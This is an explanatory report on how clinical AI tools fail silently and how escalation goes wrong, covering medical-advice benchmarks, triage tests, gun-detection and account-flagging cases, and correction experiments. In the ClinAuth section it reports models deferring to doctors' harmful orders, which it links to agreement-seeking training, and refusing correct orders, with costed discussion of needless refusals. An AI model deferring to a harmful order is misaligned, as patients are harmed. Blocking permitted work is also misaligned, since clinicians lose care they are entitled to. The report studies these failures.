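The further an option's rating is from the middle of the scale, the worse the harm an error about it could cause. Omitting an option rated 9, or recommending one rated 1, could cause severe harm, such as permanent injury or death. An error counted as severe only if all three raters agreed.

In the July 2026 version, Wu and colleagues report results for 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before they answer. The share of cases in which following the advice could have caused severe harm ranged from 2.9% for the best system to 24.6% for the worst. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The clinical tools did better than the general models.

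Giving no advice could have led to severe harm in 37% of cases. The worst system did better than that, but it still left about two thirds as many patients exposed to severe harm. The December 2025 version of the study used a different measure, the number of cases per severe harm, and giving no advice again did worse than every model.

The December version had another control, which chose options at random. Omissions made up 63.9% of that control's errors, so part of the predominance of omissions comes from how the benchmark is built. If the July version has a similar baseline, its figure of more than 80% should be compared with about 64%, not 50%. The models still seem to lean towards omissions, but less strongly than the 80% figure alone suggests.

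The scoring may also exaggerate omissions. A language model compared each answer with the list and often counted a step as missing when the answer only implied it. Many of the omissions involved counselling and follow-up, which a specialist might leave to the doctor who asked the question. But Wu and colleagues used eight language models to suggest the options before physicians reviewed them, so the list might not include a step that every model overlooked.

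They warn that the percentages describe this set of cases, not rates of harm in practice. A doctor who receives incomplete advice may know what to add. But they point out that incomplete advice from a system she trusts looks just like complete advice, so she has no particular reason to check for gaps.

### What physicians left out

Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study to see how physicians use such advice. Each of 101 US generalist physicians wrote management plans for six of the cases. They could use only conventional references for two cases, a chat with GPT-5.4 for another two, and any resource for the last two. Their plans scored modestly higher in both conditions that allowed AI, but still below those of leading models alone.

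One reason is that physicians often left appropriate steps that GPT-5.4 had recommended out of their plans. The researchers found such omissions in many of the 222 responses they examined in which physicians had exchanged messages with the model. Physicians also thought of steps that the model had missed. If the physicians had added everything the model suggested to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians or the model did.

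Some of these omissions were probably deliberate, since a physician may have disagreed with the advice or thought a step too obvious to write down. The scoring also ignored cost, so a plan that included every suggested test could score well in the study but be less suitable for a clinic with a limited budget. Physicians sent an average of only 1.8 messages per conversation, but those who sent more did not score higher.

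An auditor who sees only the finished plan can't tell whether the software failed to mention a step or the physician dropped it. The hospital needs better advice from the software if the step was never mentioned, but better advice may change nothing if the physician dropped it. The auditor therefore needs the physician's conversation with the software as well as the plan.

### A right diagnosis with missing steps

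NOHARM tests one answer to one question, but hospital care involves a series of decisions. A system could leave out an urgent test on the first day and still name the right disease on the fifth. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined how often this happens.

The study used 300 cases from three sources: 96 admissions to the cardiology department of a Chinese teaching hospital, 96 cases from MIMIC-IV (a database of US hospital records), and 108 written teaching cases from ASCENT (a public benchmark). The study tested seven AI systems on the Chinese cases and four of those systems on the rest.

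The researchers replayed each case in stages. At each stage, the system received the test results and other facts available by then, but not the doctors' opinions or plans. It had to choose tests and treatments and decide where the patient should go next. At the last stage, it also gave a final diagnosis.

Reviewers then rated every decision for potential harm, from 0 (none) to 3 (severe). They knew the patient's final diagnosis but had to judge each decision on the evidence available at the time. An omission counted as unacceptable only if the action was due at that stage or the system had explicitly declined it. This prevented one missed test from counting as a new error every day.

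The table covers only runs that ended in an acceptable final diagnosis. It shows the share with at least one decision that could cause moderate or severe harm, and the share with at least one clinically unacceptable decision.

| Source | Potentially harmful decision (95% confidence interval) | Unacceptable decision |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese hospital | 55.2% (42.9% to 66.9%) | 24.8% |
| MIMIC-IV | 76.2% (59.5% to 87.5%) | 51.0% |
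| ASCENT | 39.6% (25.8% to 55.3%) | 24.3% |

The most common failure in the Chinese cases was omitting a time-critical action, which accounted for 42.0% of the failures that reviewers identified. Settling on a diagnosis too early came next, at 15.0%. The share of decisions that were potentially harmful also rose, from 23% at admission to 29% at the last stage before the final decision.

The differences between sources don't show that one hospital's patients are in more danger. The strongest models ran only on the Chinese cases, partly because MIMIC-IV's rules bar researchers from sending its records to public AI services. Among the three single models that ran on every source, the figure for the Chinese hospital was 63.6%, closer to the MIMIC-IV figure. The ASCENT cases also had about half as many stages as the others, so a system had fewer chances to make a harmful decision.

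More capable models performed better but still had the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of its runs on the Chinese cases, but about 35% of those successful runs included a potentially harmful decision.

A system can omit a test and still get the diagnosis right, partly because of how the replay works. The real doctors' tests stayed in the record, so a system that failed to order an electrocardiogram the doctors had ordered still received the result at a later stage. On a ward where staff relied on the system to suggest tests, they might not order the electrocardiogram, in which case there would be no result. The system's final diagnosis in such a replay therefore depends partly on tests ordered by the doctors it is supposed to help, and it might reach fewer correct diagnoses if its omissions led to missing results.

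No patient received care based on these decisions, so the percentages measure potential harm. A doctor would have overruled some of the decisions and added some of the actions the systems missed. Chen and colleagues also tested whether feedback could correct the errors, but their main results describe the systems without human help.

### Do clinicians agree that an omission is harmful?

These figures depend on who does the rating. In a pilot, ten people with clinical backgrounds rated the same 50 decisions, each the first error identified in a run. Chen and colleagues measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.16 on whether a decision could cause moderate or severe harm and 0.28 on whether it contained an error at all.

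Kappa tends to be low when all the cases are similar, and these 50 had already been selected as errors. But agreement was also poor in the main study, which included all kinds of decisions. Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure, was 0.23 for harm, compared with 0.63 for whether the final diagnosis was acceptable.

Omissions probably account for much of the difficulty in tracing harm. To call an omission harmful, a reviewer has to decide whether the action was necessary, how soon it was due and what would have happened if it had been taken. Two experienced cardiologists could disagree about whether a scan can wait until morning.

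The NOHARM raters appear to have agreed far more, with scores within the accepted range for 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate options. However, scores of 7, 8 and 9 for the same option counted as agreement, although a 7 means that omitting it would cause mild harm and a 9 means severe harm. The raters were also given a specific action to rate, whereas the trajectory reviewers had to notice what was missing. The NOHARM figure is therefore good evidence that physicians agree on what a doctor should do, but weaker evidence that they agree on how much harm an omission would cause.

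Chen and colleagues had three people rate each decision and used the middle score. If the scores were far apart, one of three senior physicians decided. All three had co-written the paper and helped to define the criteria, so a panel from another hospital might well produce a different figure from 55.2%. The confidence interval doesn't include that uncertainty, because it covers only the choice of cases.

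A language model that rated every decision judged 50.0% potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% by the clinicians' standard. Even when the model rated the potential harm as severe, the clinicians gave a lower rating 71% of the time. If the researchers had relied on the model alone, they would have reported that about three quarters of the correctly diagnosed Chinese cases included a potentially harmful decision, rather than 55.2%.

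### Models that let a harmful order through

A system can also fail by not objecting to what a person proposes. *ClinAuth*, a benchmark presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, places a language model in a simulated hospital. The model reviews a senior doctor's treatment decisions and controls access to the patient's record. The researchers varied the doctor's tone and the incentives given to the model.

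Across 20,000 simulations, leading models let through 37.33% of the harmful decisions and refused 17.08% of the correct ones. The paper calls the failure to object "clinical omission bias" and links it to training that encourages models to agree with people. A model may also let a harmful order through because it doesn't recognise the danger, and the overall rate doesn't distinguish between the two causes. A hospital would need to know which applies, since more medical knowledge won't help a model that recognises a dangerous dose but defers to the doctor.

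When the model hasn't checked an order, its silence is particularly hard to notice. The order goes through as it would if the model had checked it and found nothing wrong, and the doctor may even feel reassured.

### Sampling the silent cases

The most direct way to find silent failures is to review cases in which the system gave no warning. Suppose the invented hospital picks 100 of its 865 silent cases at random and has clinicians read the records. Ten of the 865 are misses, so on average the sample will contain only about one. The chance that it contains none is about 29%:

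chance of finding none = (765/865) × (764/864) × … × (756/856) ≈ 0.29

Each fraction is the chance that another of the ten missed patients falls outside the sample. If the reviewers find no missed patients in a sample of 100, there could still be as many as 24 among the 865, at the usual 95% confidence level, but the hospital may conclude that the alert misses nobody. The hospital would have to review about 225 records to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the ten.

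The hospital can find more misses with the same number of reviews by linking silent cases to later outcomes. Suppose that 65 of the 865 patients later had an unplanned transfer to intensive care, a visit from the resuscitation team or an unexpected death, and that these 65 include eight of the ten misses. The hospital could review all 65 and another 35 chosen at random from the other 800. It would then find those eight misses with the same 100 reviews.

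The 35 random cases are still necessary because outcomes don't reveal every miss. If a nurse noticed just in time that a patient was deteriorating, the patient may never have reached intensive care, even though no alert fired. Other patients go home and become seriously ill elsewhere. The hospital has only about a 9% chance of finding one of the two remaining misses among the 35. If it finds one, that case represents about 23 patients in the estimate (800 divided by 35), so the estimated total would jump from 8 to about 31. The hospital should therefore report a range and combine samples from several months.

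Chen and colleagues used a similar design to choose which runs clinicians would rate. They sampled a larger share of the runs the language model had flagged than of those it had cleared, and weighted each sampled run by the number of runs it represented. Because clinicians also rated cleared runs, the team could correct for harm the model had missed, not only for its false alarms.

Reviewers should see only what staff could have known at the time, and they shouldn't know whether an alert fired. The hospital can mix some alerted cases into the sample so that reviewers can't assume the system was silent in every case. Since clinicians disagree so much about omissions, at least two should read each record, and the hospital should report how often reviewers disagreed.

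### Test cases and missing data

Reviewing records takes weeks, which is too slow to catch a data feed that stopped last night. Sending test cases through the live system is faster. The hospital could create a fictitious patient whose blood pressure falls to 80 over 40 and check that an alert reaches a nurse's device within five minutes. This tests the whole route, including the laboratory code, the server and the paging system, whereas testing the model alone would cover only the calculation. Staff need to know that the patient isn't real so that nobody spends time looking for him.

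A test every hour should reveal a complete failure within about an hour. Intermittent faults are harder to find. If the server skips 5% of its checks, 20 tests have a 36% chance of missing the fault, and 60 tests have about a 5% chance. These figures apply only if the fault occurs at random. If the server skips checks only when it is overloaded, tests run at four in the morning might never detect the fault.

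Test cases also cover only the failures that someone has thought of. A hospital can add cases from its own incidents and hazard analysis. For example, it could enter one test patient whose medicine is listed under the new internal code and another whose medicine is listed only under its brand name.

The hospital can also monitor for missing alerts and missing data. Suppose 1,000 patients pass through in 30 days, producing 135 alerts, or 4.5 a day. If alerts arrive at random, only about 1% of days should pass without one anywhere in the hospital, so a day with no alerts deserves an immediate check. A single ward is harder to monitor. If there are ten equally busy wards, each has no alerts on 64% of days and goes a whole week without one about 4% of the time. Some ward in the hospital would therefore have a week without alerts roughly every other week, even if nothing were wrong.

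Monitoring the inputs is therefore better, because they arrive far more often than alerts. If a ward normally sends 200 blood results a day, an hour or two without any during a busy morning is a much clearer sign of a fault than a lack of alerts. The hospital should count results by type, since the total can look normal even when results for one test have stopped arriving. It should also record how many patients the software scored, because a patient who never entered the system will not show up as missing data.

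Someone has to be responsible for responding to these checks. Otherwise the hospital has only added another dashboard that nobody reads.

### The cost of more warnings

The hospital can reduce silent failures by lowering its threshold so that the system warns more often. Raising sensitivity from 80% to 90% this way gets help to only one more patient, even if nurses respond as reliably as before, and adds 95 false alerts. At ten minutes each, those alerts take nearly 16 hours of nursing time.

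If nurses rely on silence and find only a fifth of the missed patients, the same lower threshold helps 2.5 more patients, or one for every 38 extra false alerts. Extra warnings therefore help more where people have stopped checking for themselves. But the benefit disappears if the extra alerts reduce nurses' response rate to true alerts from 70% to about 64%. The lower threshold also reduces the share of patients without an alert who are deteriorating from 1.2% to 0.7%. That makes silence more trustworthy, which may make nurses even less inclined to check.

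Unnecessary refusals are an even bigger problem when harmful orders are rare. In *ClinAuth*, about half of the cases were harmful. If a hospital used a model with the same error rates to check 1,000 orders, of which only ten were harmful, it would stop about six harmful orders, let four through and refuse 169 correct ones. Doctors would have to contest about 27 refusals for each harmful order the model stopped, and some patients would receive the right treatment late. Most hospitals would switch the model off or let doctors override it with a click, which doctors would soon do out of habit.

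A hospital should decide where to accept frequent interruptions based on the severity of the possible harm. It may be reasonable to interrupt a doctor 27 times to prevent one lethal dose, but not to prevent one unnecessary vitamin test.

When advice omits a step, a longer answer is not always better. Wu and colleagues found that instructions to be complete improved the scores of general models but lowered those of specialised clinical tools. Having another model review the advice reduced errors when the final reviewer was a strong model. The review could fill a gap before the doctor reads the advice, so it need not add another warning. However, the researchers measured only the quality of the written recommendations, not whether doctors acted on them.

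A hospital can also make silence easier to interpret without interrupting anybody. The screen could show "low score at 02:10" or "not scored since 20:00, blood results missing" beside a patient's name instead of a blank space. The nurse could then see which patients the software had scored as low risk and which it had not scored. She might still read "low score" as an all-clear, so the hospital should test the wording with its nurses and keep the four-hourly checks for every patient.

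## How does escalation go wrong, in both directions?

When a nurse or software notices a problem, the case still has to reach someone who can deal with it. Escalation fails when the message comes too late, goes to the wrong person or is never sent. It also fails when too many messages go out, because needless calls take up responders' time and can hurt the people responders are sent to help.

### Seven steps

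Escalating a case at the invented hospital takes seven steps, and any of them can fail while the others work.

| Step | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Noticing | The patient is away having a scan when the nurse makes her round |
| Judging urgency | The nurse leaves him for the morning round, but he needs a doctor within the hour |
| Choosing the recipient | She calls the surgeon who operated on him instead of the intensive care team |
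| Delivering the message | The doctor's pager has a flat battery |
| Acknowledgement | Six doctors receive the message, and each assumes that another has answered |
| Action | A doctor accepts the call but can't leave another emergency |
| Standing down | The nurse cancels the call on her screen, but a colleague has already repeated it by phone |

When the message goes to six doctors, no one doctor is responsible for answering it. The paging log shows six successful deliveries, so an auditor who checks only delivery will find nothing wrong. The hospital could make responsibility clear by sending the message to one named doctor and passing it to the next if she doesn't accept it within, say, five minutes.

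Standing down is easy to overlook because it matters only after a false alarm. People who receive an alert pass it on by phone or in the corridor, so a cancellation sent only to the original recipients won't reach everyone who has heard about the alert.

### When is a call worth making?

Let p be the probability that a case is real. If the nurse calls, she risks a needless call, and if she doesn't, she risks a missed case:

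expected cost of calling = (1 − p) × cost of a needless call

expected cost of not calling = p × cost of a missed case

She should call when not calling has the higher expected cost. Rearranging gives a threshold:

call if p > cost of a needless call / (cost of a needless call + cost of a missed case)

If a missed case does 19 times as much harm as a needless call, the threshold for calling is a 1 in 20, or 5%, chance of deterioration. Calling about 20 patients who each have that chance means 19 needless calls on average, which together do as much harm as missing the one patient who deteriorates.

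About 30% of the hospital's alerts are true, which is well above the threshold. At the second site only 7.5% are true, but a nurse should still answer them, so alerts can be worth having even when more than 90% are false.

This assumes that a call always prevents the harm. If a call helps only half of the patients who need it, the benefit of calling about a true case falls from 19 to 9.5, and the threshold rises to 1/10.5, or about 9.5%. The second site's alerts would no longer be worth a call. The probabilities also have to be calibrated, as with a rule for abstention.

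The harm from a needless call is the hardest input to estimate, because it often falls on someone other than the caller. A needless call to a doctor takes ten minutes of her time, and another patient may wait longer for her. If the call goes to the police, the person they come to see may suffer most of the harm.

### When the team can't answer every alert

Suppose a response team can answer only 50 of the hospital's 135 alerts. If it picks them without regard to risk, it will reach about 15 of the 40 patients with true alerts and miss about 25. If it ranks the alerts by risk and 30 of the top 50 are true, it will miss 10.

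The 85 alerts the hospital doesn't answer would then include those ten patients, so about 12% of those alerts would be true. That is more than twice the 5% threshold, so the hospital would be ignoring alerts worth answering. If the next alert in the ranking has a 20% chance of being true, answering it would save an expected 0.2 × 19 − 0.8 × 1 = 3 units of cost. The hospital can compare that saving with the cost of hiring more staff.

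False alarms also delay help for the patients the team does reach. Suppose five alerts arrive together, only one is true, and each takes 20 minutes to check. If the team answers them in random order, the patient with the true alert waits 40 minutes on average and 80 at worst. Chicago's police also slowed down when the gunfire detector sent them out more often, because more calls competed for the same officers.

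Ranking alerts adjusts to the day's workload. If the hospital instead raised the alert's threshold until it produced only 50 alerts, the team would have nothing to do on quiet days, when it could have answered some lower-risk alerts, and too much on busy ones. The ranking should depend on both the probability and how much a quick response would help, since a patient with a 30% chance of internal bleeding may need a doctor sooner than one with a 60% chance of a mild infection.

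### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the tendency to respond less often, or more slowly, after receiving many alerts. *From model failure to system harm* cites evidence that clinicians accepted fewer alerts as notifications repeated, which fits this definition. A high override rate, like the one at the Department of Veterans Affairs, is weaker evidence of fatigue, because clinicians also override alerts they have read and correctly judged to be wrong.

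A low response rate to alerts can improve, as it did at Penda Health. To separate fatigue from sensible disagreement, an auditor could compare how the same nurses respond to true alerts after quiet shifts and after busy ones.

Fatigue makes a needless call more harmful, because each false alarm makes people less likely to answer the next true one. When the hospital in the earlier example lowered its threshold, 95 extra false alerts reduced the response to true alerts from 70% to 65%. With 45 true alerts, that means about 2.25 more ignored patients, or 0.024 for each false alert. If missing a patient is 19 times as harmful as a needless call, fatigue raises the harm of each needless call from 1 to 1.45. The threshold for calling then rises from 5% to about 7%.

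### How ChatGPT Health judged urgency

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health service for the public, in January 2026. Its users may have no nurse or doctor to correct its advice. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) tested how well the service triages cases, or sorts them by how soon they need care.

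The study used 30 medical scenarios, each with one version that gave only symptoms and history and another that added findings such as blood results. It tested each version under 16 conditions, varying the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether someone had played down or exaggerated the problem, for a total of 960 responses. Three physicians had decided the right level of urgency for each case. The table covers the half of the cases for which only one level was acceptable.

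| Right level of care | Responses | ChatGPT Health chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 128 | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% |

The system under-triaged 33 of the 64 emergency responses (51.6%), recommending that the patient see a doctor within 24–48 hours. It over-triaged 64.8% of the cases that could have been managed at home, mostly by advising a routine appointment, but sent none of them to the emergency department.

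The 52% figure for emergencies comes from only two illnesses, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In one version of the asthma case, the system identified a rising carbon dioxide level as a warning sign but played it down because the patient could still speak in full sentences. It made no such errors in 128 further responses about strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and tears in the aorta. The 52% is therefore a reason for concern about emergencies that develop gradually, but it is a poor estimate of the error rate for emergencies in general.

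Tools can also push people towards care they don't need. *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* describes a randomised trial in which people judged the urgency of cases before and after using ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-checking app. The share of self-care cases they recognised fell from 16.3% to 8.1% with ChatGPT and rose from 13.1% to 36.9% with Ada.

### Reassurance and crisis messages

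In some of Ramaswamy and colleagues' cases, the patient mentioned what a friend or relative thought, for example that it was "nothing serious". When two levels of urgency were acceptable, such remarks raised the share of shifted recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3% (odds ratio 11.7, 95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6). They had no significant effect when only one level was acceptable.

The paper's abstract emphasises that most shifts were towards less urgent care, but the majority was slim, at 21 of 40. Eight of the 40 shifts occurred in cases without a relative's reassuring remark. Of the other 32, 30 stayed within the range the physicians considered acceptable. A relative's reassurance can thus affect a borderline recommendation, but the study gives little evidence that it leads to a routine visit being recommended in a clear emergency.

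The results for crisis messages are more worrying. ChatGPT Health can display a banner linking to a suicide helpline. When a patient with suicidal thoughts and a method in mind described only symptoms, the banner appeared in all 16 responses. When the message also included normal laboratory results, which had no bearing on the danger, the banner appeared in none of 16. Across seven suicide scenarios in two versions each, only four of the 14 versions ever triggered the banner. It appeared more reliably for a patient who had not thought of a method than for patients who had.

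The system still advised the patient with a method in mind to see a doctor within 24–48 hours, and the physicians accepted this advice. But that patient might need someone to talk to within minutes. Other chatbots also give incomplete crisis advice. *Large language models for late-life depression*, a benchmark of three chatbots, found that 40% of ChatGPT's crisis responses were complete, compared with 27% of Gemini's and 13% of Doubao's.

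### A retest with other models

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, argue that much of the emergency result comes from the test's format. The original prompt made the system choose one of four letters and barred it from asking questions. The researchers gave the 60 cases, without the variations in race, sex and relatives' opinions, to six other models in four formats. The table shows how often the models under-triaged the four emergency cases.

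| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Letter | 20.8% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50.0% |

Language models rated every under-triaged free-text answer to the rewritten cases "24–48 hours". Many of these answers told the patient to see someone the same day and to go to the emergency department if, for example, a blood sugar reading was high. The scale had no level for "today", and the models had to ignore conditional advice. A doctor who reviewed two of these answers judged them safe.

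In a separate experiment, the format had the opposite effect. Three models recommended emergency care for an asthma case in 0% to 24% of runs when they had to choose a letter, but in every run when they answered freely.

The retest didn't include ChatGPT Health, so it can't show how that product would have done in another format. It does show that the 52% should not be treated as a rate for real conversations. Some of the disagreement is medical, since the reviewing doctor doubted that the asthma case without test results required an immediate trip to hospital. The three original physicians had agreed closely, but one of them had compiled the guidelines all three used.

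Conditional advice is also risky, because the patient has to finish the triage. "Go now if your blood sugar is high" may be sensible, but to follow it the patient must have a meter and use it. Participants in Bean and colleagues' study often failed to make good use of a model's suggestions. A better test would let the model ask questions, give it scripted answers and then score its final recommendation, as Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose.

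### Two cases that involved the police

In both of the following cases, software flagged a possible threat, and the people who reviewed it decided not to involve the police. In one case, police went to the school anyway.

| | Kenwood High School, Maryland | Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| What the software flagged | A bag of crisps, as a gun | A ChatGPT account, for violent content |
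| Threshold for telling the police | Reviewers confirm the alert | Credible and imminent planning of violence |
| Reviewers' decision | Cancel the alert | Ban the account without telling the police |
| What followed | Police pointed guns at a student | The user killed eight people eight months later |
| Step in dispute | Standing down | Judging urgency |

### The cancelled gun alert

On 20 October 2025, a student was outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County after football practice. He told The Baltimore Banner that police pointed guns at him, handcuffed him, searched him and found only a crisp bag. The county's schools use Omnilert, which searches video from more than 7,000 cameras for guns. According to Campus Safety's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun by Maryland High School*, the company blamed the lighting, the colours on the bag and the way the student held it.

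Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), a joint statement with the police and a county councilman, gives this timeline:

- 7:04 p.m.: Omnilert issues an alert for review.
- 7:05 to 7:06 p.m.: Two school safety officials and a safe-schools facilitator with the county police review the alert and cancel it.
- 7:17 p.m.: The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours.
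- 7:23 p.m.: The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

The review worked, since three people rejected the alert within two minutes. But administrators also receive alerts and cancellations "for awareness purposes", and Campus Safety reports that the principal did not at first know about the cancellation. She then contacted the police through a separate route that bypassed the reviewers. A facilitator with the county police had helped cancel the alert 17 minutes before the first officer arrived, but that evidently didn't stop the response.

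The school system promised to use annual training to remind staff what the notifications are for, and told administrators to take concerns directly to senior officials. The police promised to remind school officers of after-hours procedures. These measures depend on people remembering the procedure when they believe a student has a gun. Withholding alerts from principals until reviewers had confirmed them would be more reliable, but a school could lose two minutes' warning of a real attack.

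A few weeks later, another Omnilert alert brought police to Parkville High School, where they found no weapon, as WMAR's *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school* reports. With so many cameras, even rare errors add up. If each of 7,000 cameras produced one false alert every ten years, reviewers would see about two a day. If one cancellation in 500 failed to stop a police response, officers would make more than one needless trip to a school each year.

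### The banned ChatGPT account

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, including five students and an educational assistant at the secondary school, and then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025.

OpenAI's vice-president of global policy wrote to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether it broke the company's rules and whether to tell the police (O'Leary, 2026). They banned the account but did not find "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for a referral to the police.

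Accounts differ on how close the decision was. Fortune (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that about a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities. The people suing OpenAI allege that two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting Canadian police, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). No court has ruled on that allegation.

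She kept using ChatGPT after the ban. OpenAI discovered her second account after the police released her name, and then gave that account to the police. OpenAI has said in court that none of her more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, and that her use fell from about 30 messages a day between January and October 2025 to about three a day from November. The figures run well past the June ban, so they presumably include the second account. Messages she sent after June could not have informed the original decision, but if OpenAI had recognised her, they might have given it another chance to reconsider.

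O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user might not discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the June account. The company also promised direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return.

According to the letter, the criteria changed "several months ago", but Global News reports that OpenAI did not answer its questions about the exact date. The date matters because, if the criteria changed before the attack, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had already banned. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that in March the minister asked OpenAI to apply the new criteria to every message it had flagged in the past year.

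The lawsuits may produce more evidence about what the reviewers saw. On 3 December 2026, a US judge rejected OpenAI's request to keep the conversations sealed, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026). She allowed the parties to withhold only instructions for making weapons and one person's name. Even a full record can't establish whether a referral in June would have prevented an attack the following February.

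### How low should the threshold for reporting be?

Under Canadian privacy law, companies "may" disclose personal information if they believe there is a risk of significant harm, so companies set the threshold themselves. Vincent Paquin, a psychiatry researcher quoted in Global News' *OpenAI’s handling of Tumbler Ridge shooter info opens regulation questions*, sees a risk in letting AI developers decide for themselves what is safe. British Columbia's premier has called for a national threshold.

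The cost formula supports a low threshold for reporting, since a mass shooting is far worse than a needless report. Requiring signs of imminent planning would probably also miss dangerous people who haven't chosen a date or don't tell a chatbot about it.

On the other side, Michael Geist, a law professor quoted in BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, warns that lower thresholds for mandatory reporting could harm privacy. He compares them to having Google monitor emails and report on the people who write them. Mike Zajko, a sociologist, says compulsory reporting would add to existing concerns about surveillance. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a law firm's critical account, relays OpenAI's objection that unannounced police visits could distress young people. The Kenwood student's experience suggests that a police visit can cause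 worse harm than distress.

False accusations are hard to avoid because attackers are rare. Suppose 100 of a chatbot's 100 million users are planning an attack, and the company reports 80 of them to the police along with one in every 10,000 other users. Police would receive about 10,080 reports, of which 0.8% would be true, or about one real attacker for every 125 innocent people.

If every true report prevented an attack, the policy would be worthwhile as long as a missed attack was more than 125 times as bad as a false report. Most people would probably accept that ratio if a false report led to a brief conversation with a trained officer, though fewer would if it led to an armed response. If only one true report in a hundred prevented an attack, the ratio would have to exceed 12,500. The case for a lower threshold therefore depends heavily on what police do with a report and whether they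 have time to investigate it, neither of which the company controls.

Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, argues in Global News' *AI regulation and Canadians’ privacy in wake of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) that the country can protect people from imminent harm and preserve their privacy with "appropriate thresholds". Bill C-34, which the federal government introduced in June 2026, does not set a threshold. According to Mondaq's *New Digital Safety Regime Raises The Bar For Social Media Platforms*, the bill would require chatbot companies to have safeguards for users in crisis, and a new regulator could issue guidance on when to contact the police.

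That guidance could also cover who else might receive a report. A user who describes violent thoughts but no plan may need a mental health worker more than a police officer, and a needless visit from a mental health worker would probably do less harm. A company could then escalate cases with a lower probability of violence without reporting more people to the police, if local services had enough staff to respond.

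## What should happen once an error has been found?

A doctor who finds a mistake in the software's advice can protect the patient by ignoring the advice and ordering the care the patient needs. But the software may go on advising staff about the same patient, and it may make the same mistake with someone else. So the hospital also has to correct the software and find out why nobody caught the error sooner.

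### Telling a system that it is wrong

Many systems let people only accept or reject an output. Chen and colleagues, who found potentially harmful decisions behind many correct diagnoses, also tested whether rejection alone is enough to correct an AI system. They took the first serious error in a replayed case, kept everything up to that point unchanged, and ran the same system through the next two stages with different kinds of feedback.

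Some runs continued with no feedback. In others, the system was told only that its decision had not been accepted and that it should reconsider. In the rest, it was also told what was wrong, what to do instead and why. Clinicians rated the results for 150 errors, 50 from each of the three sources of cases, without knowing which feedback the system had received.

| Feedback | Error resolved at the next stage | New potentially unsafe problem within two stages |
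|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 16.0% |
| Bare rejection | 24.8% | 19.7% |
| Explained correction | 73.6% | 30.2% |

Rejecting a decision without explanation worked hardly better than saying nothing, because the system had no information about which part was wrong. Corrections with an explanation resolved about three times as many errors, and they worked about as well in ordinary prose (72.6%) as in a structured form. A hospital that gives its doctors a "reject" button should add a box for reasons and make sure the software receives what they type.

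The explained corrections also increased the rate of new problems by 10.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 19.1). Of every 100 errors that received an explained correction, about 40 ended in a safe recovery. In about 21, the system fixed the error but then made a new, potentially unsafe decision. In 13, it fixed the error but its next decision was still clinically unacceptable, and in 26 it did not fix the error.

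Explaining is still better than rejecting without an explanation. After a bare rejection, only 15% of the errors led to an acceptable and safe decision at the next stage, so at most about 15% can have ended in a safe recovery.

### Why new problems follow a correction

Chen and colleagues suggest that corrections can become outdated. Suppose the invented hospital's software recommends fluids for a patient with heart failure, and one night the doctor tells it to recommend a diuretic, a drug that removes fluid, instead. By morning, the patient's blood pressure has dropped and his kidneys are working poorly, so the diuretic could now harm him. If the system still treats the doctor's message as an instruction, it will keep recommending the drug.

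Some evidence supports this. Claims unsupported by the latest evidence made up 21% of the new problems after an explained correction, compared with 13% after a bare rejection. But if each affected run had one new problem, such claims would explain only a little over a third of the 10.5-point difference.

Faulty corrections may explain some of the rest. A language model drafted the corrections, and the clinicians judged 72% clinically valid but said 9% introduced a risk of their own. Chen and colleagues describe these risky corrections as few, but if every one led to a new problem, they could account for most of the difference. A corrected system may also change more of its plan, which gives it more new decisions to get wrong. The experiment can't separate these causes.

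A language model had also picked out the original errors, and the clinicians confirmed only 84 of the 150. In many of the other cases, the system's decision was probably acceptable and the correction was mistaken. The results were similar for the 84 confirmed errors, where new problems were 11 points more common after an explained correction than after a rejection, so mistaken corrections do not explain the main finding.

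No clinicians worked live with the systems. A doctor on a ward might write a better correction than the model did, and she could correct the system again when the next results arrived, but she might also have less time to explain her reasons. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a system needs reasons, but it can't show how often corrected software would endanger patients whose doctors were still watching it.

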